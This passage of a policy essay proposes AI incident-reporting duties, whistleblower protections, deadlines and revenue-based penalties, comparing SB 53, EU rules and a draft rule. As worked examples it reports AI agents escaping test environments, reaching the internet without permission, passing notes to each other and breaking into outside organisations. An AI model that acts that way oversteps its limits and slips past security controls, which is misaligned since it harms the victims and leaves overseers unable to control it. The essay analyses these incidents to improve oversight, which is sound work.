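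In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the training-compute threshold. Officials then know that a large model exists, perhaps before its release, but not what it can do. Under the Code of Practice, signatories also give the AI Office a report on the model's risks, normally by the time they put the model on the market.

Rules could also list hallmarks of risky AI tests, like those the UK uses for tax schemes. A developer might have to disclose a test in advance if it turns off a model's safety filters, runs many agents on shared computers, and leaves any route to the internet. OpenAI's test had all of these features. The company could have described them on the first day, before anyone knew what the agents would do.

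### Protection for AI employees

Members of an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission more than six weeks before the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 might not have protected someone on that team who told the state. Its new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who saw agents passing notes to each other might not have suspected a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

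Protected reports can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. The list leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, which collects the incident reports. An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects a wider group of employees who tell the government about suspected violations. This law helps less when the incident breaks no rule.

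SB 53 protects employees more strongly once a dispute reaches court. If an employee shows that illegal retaliation probably contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the person who made the report every month, and share the reports with directors every quarter. Under that quarterly rule, a sighting in late May could have reached OpenAI's directors in June or not until August.

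The EU AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, but that protection would not have covered someone who reported the Hugging Face attack in July.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would help more in a case like OpenAI's. It would protect employees who report security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The employee wouldn't have to show that the company had broken a law. Employees could complain to the Labor Department and, if it took too long, sue for reinstatement and compensation.

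Wider protection might save little time on average. OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face 55 days after its team saw agents on the internet. With a 10% chance that an employee would report the problem after 10 days, the expected saving would have been 4.5 days. But a report then would have come more than a month before the attack, so even a small chance of one could have been valuable.

### A draft duty for dangerous capabilities

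The following duty combines parts of the rules for tax schemes, consumer products and devices.

| Part | Draft rule |
| --- | --- |
| Trigger | Evidence that a model has reached a danger threshold set by the developer or the regulator, or that the developer can't rule this out. Also, any case in which a model gets past a security control or enters an outside system without permission, in a test or not, whether or not it does harm |
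| Deadline | A short notice within 72 hours and a full report within 15 days. The developer counts as knowing whatever a review of its records within 30 days would have shown |
| Recipient | A government office with technical staff, in confidence. The developer also tells any affected organisation within the same 72 hours |
| Publication | The office names the model and the type of danger once the developer has fixed the weakness, and after 90 days at the latest |
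| Penalty | 0.1% of annual revenue for each week of delay, up to 3% |

Under this rule, OpenAI's first notice would have been due on 29 May, 43 days before the Hugging Face break-in. For the Medicare breach of 18 June, the records review would have been due by 18 July and the notice by 21 July, 51 days before the actual email. Anthropic's deadline for telling the victim of its earliest break-in would have fallen between 4 May and 2 June, depending on when in April the break-in happened, which is 55 to 84 days before it contacted the organisations.

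These savings assume that the reviewers find the relevant runs and that the regulator acts on the reports. The publication rule would have helped less, because 90 days from 21 July is 19 October, and Australia's prime minister announced the Medicare breach in late September. The rule would have saved time only if a quick fix had let the office publish before the 90-day period ended and before that announcement.

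A flat maximum penalty gives a late company little reason to hurry, whereas a penalty based on revenue and weeks of delay grows each week. A developer with revenue of $500 million would pay $3 million for a six-week delay, and one with $50 billion would pay $300 million. The penalty stops growing after 30 weeks, when it reaches the EU's 3% ceiling. To encourage developers to look for problems, the law could also waive or reduce penalties for incidents reported on time, though it shouldn't take away the victim's right to sue.

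### Objections

Developers may fairly object that phrases like "materially increased catastrophic risk" are too vague for them to know when a capability is dangerous enough to report. The second half of the draft trigger mostly avoids this problem, because staff can find out from security logs whether a model entered an outside system, and can check whether it had permission. The capability half remains vague. A developer could also avoid a report by skipping the test that might lead to one, so the regulator would have to require some tests.

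A broad duty could also overwhelm California's Office of Emergency Services with reports. The office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Suppose five developers each have 80 reportable cases a year, roughly the number OpenAI gave for its own losses of control. If each report takes an analyst two days, the office needs about four analysts. That's manageable, but it would need far more if developers reported every alarm from an automatic monitor to avoid penalties. The duty should therefore apply to cases that staff have confirmed, with a deadline for checking each alarm. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) lists triage of incident information among the choices California faces as it puts SB 53 into effect.

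Most of the work for developers would be searching their records, since even an accurate monitor produces many false alarms across billions of runs. The law could limit the 30-day review to runs in which a model had a possible route to outside systems. Anthropic searched runs of this kind in only about a day. The limit would miss models that find an unexpected way out, as OpenAI's did, so developers would also have to check the barriers around the other runs.

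An office that holds reports on every developer's weaknesses would also be a target for spies and criminals. SB 53 already requires California to restrict access to internal-use reports. The draft duty could go further by keeping technical details out of the first notice and letting officials inspect them at the developer's premises. This would slow the investigation a little but reduce what an intruder could steal from the office.

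Publication has a similar risk, because a notice that a model can break into a certain kind of system may help attackers before the owners can repair it. Guru told the August hearing that attackers took about two months on average to exploit a newly discovered weakness in 2018 and about five days in 2023, and that they now often start before a fix exists. The office could publish the type of danger without the method, and privately give the details to the owners of vulnerable systems. If attackers are already using the weakness, silence helps them more than it helps the owners, so the office should warn people before the fix is ready.
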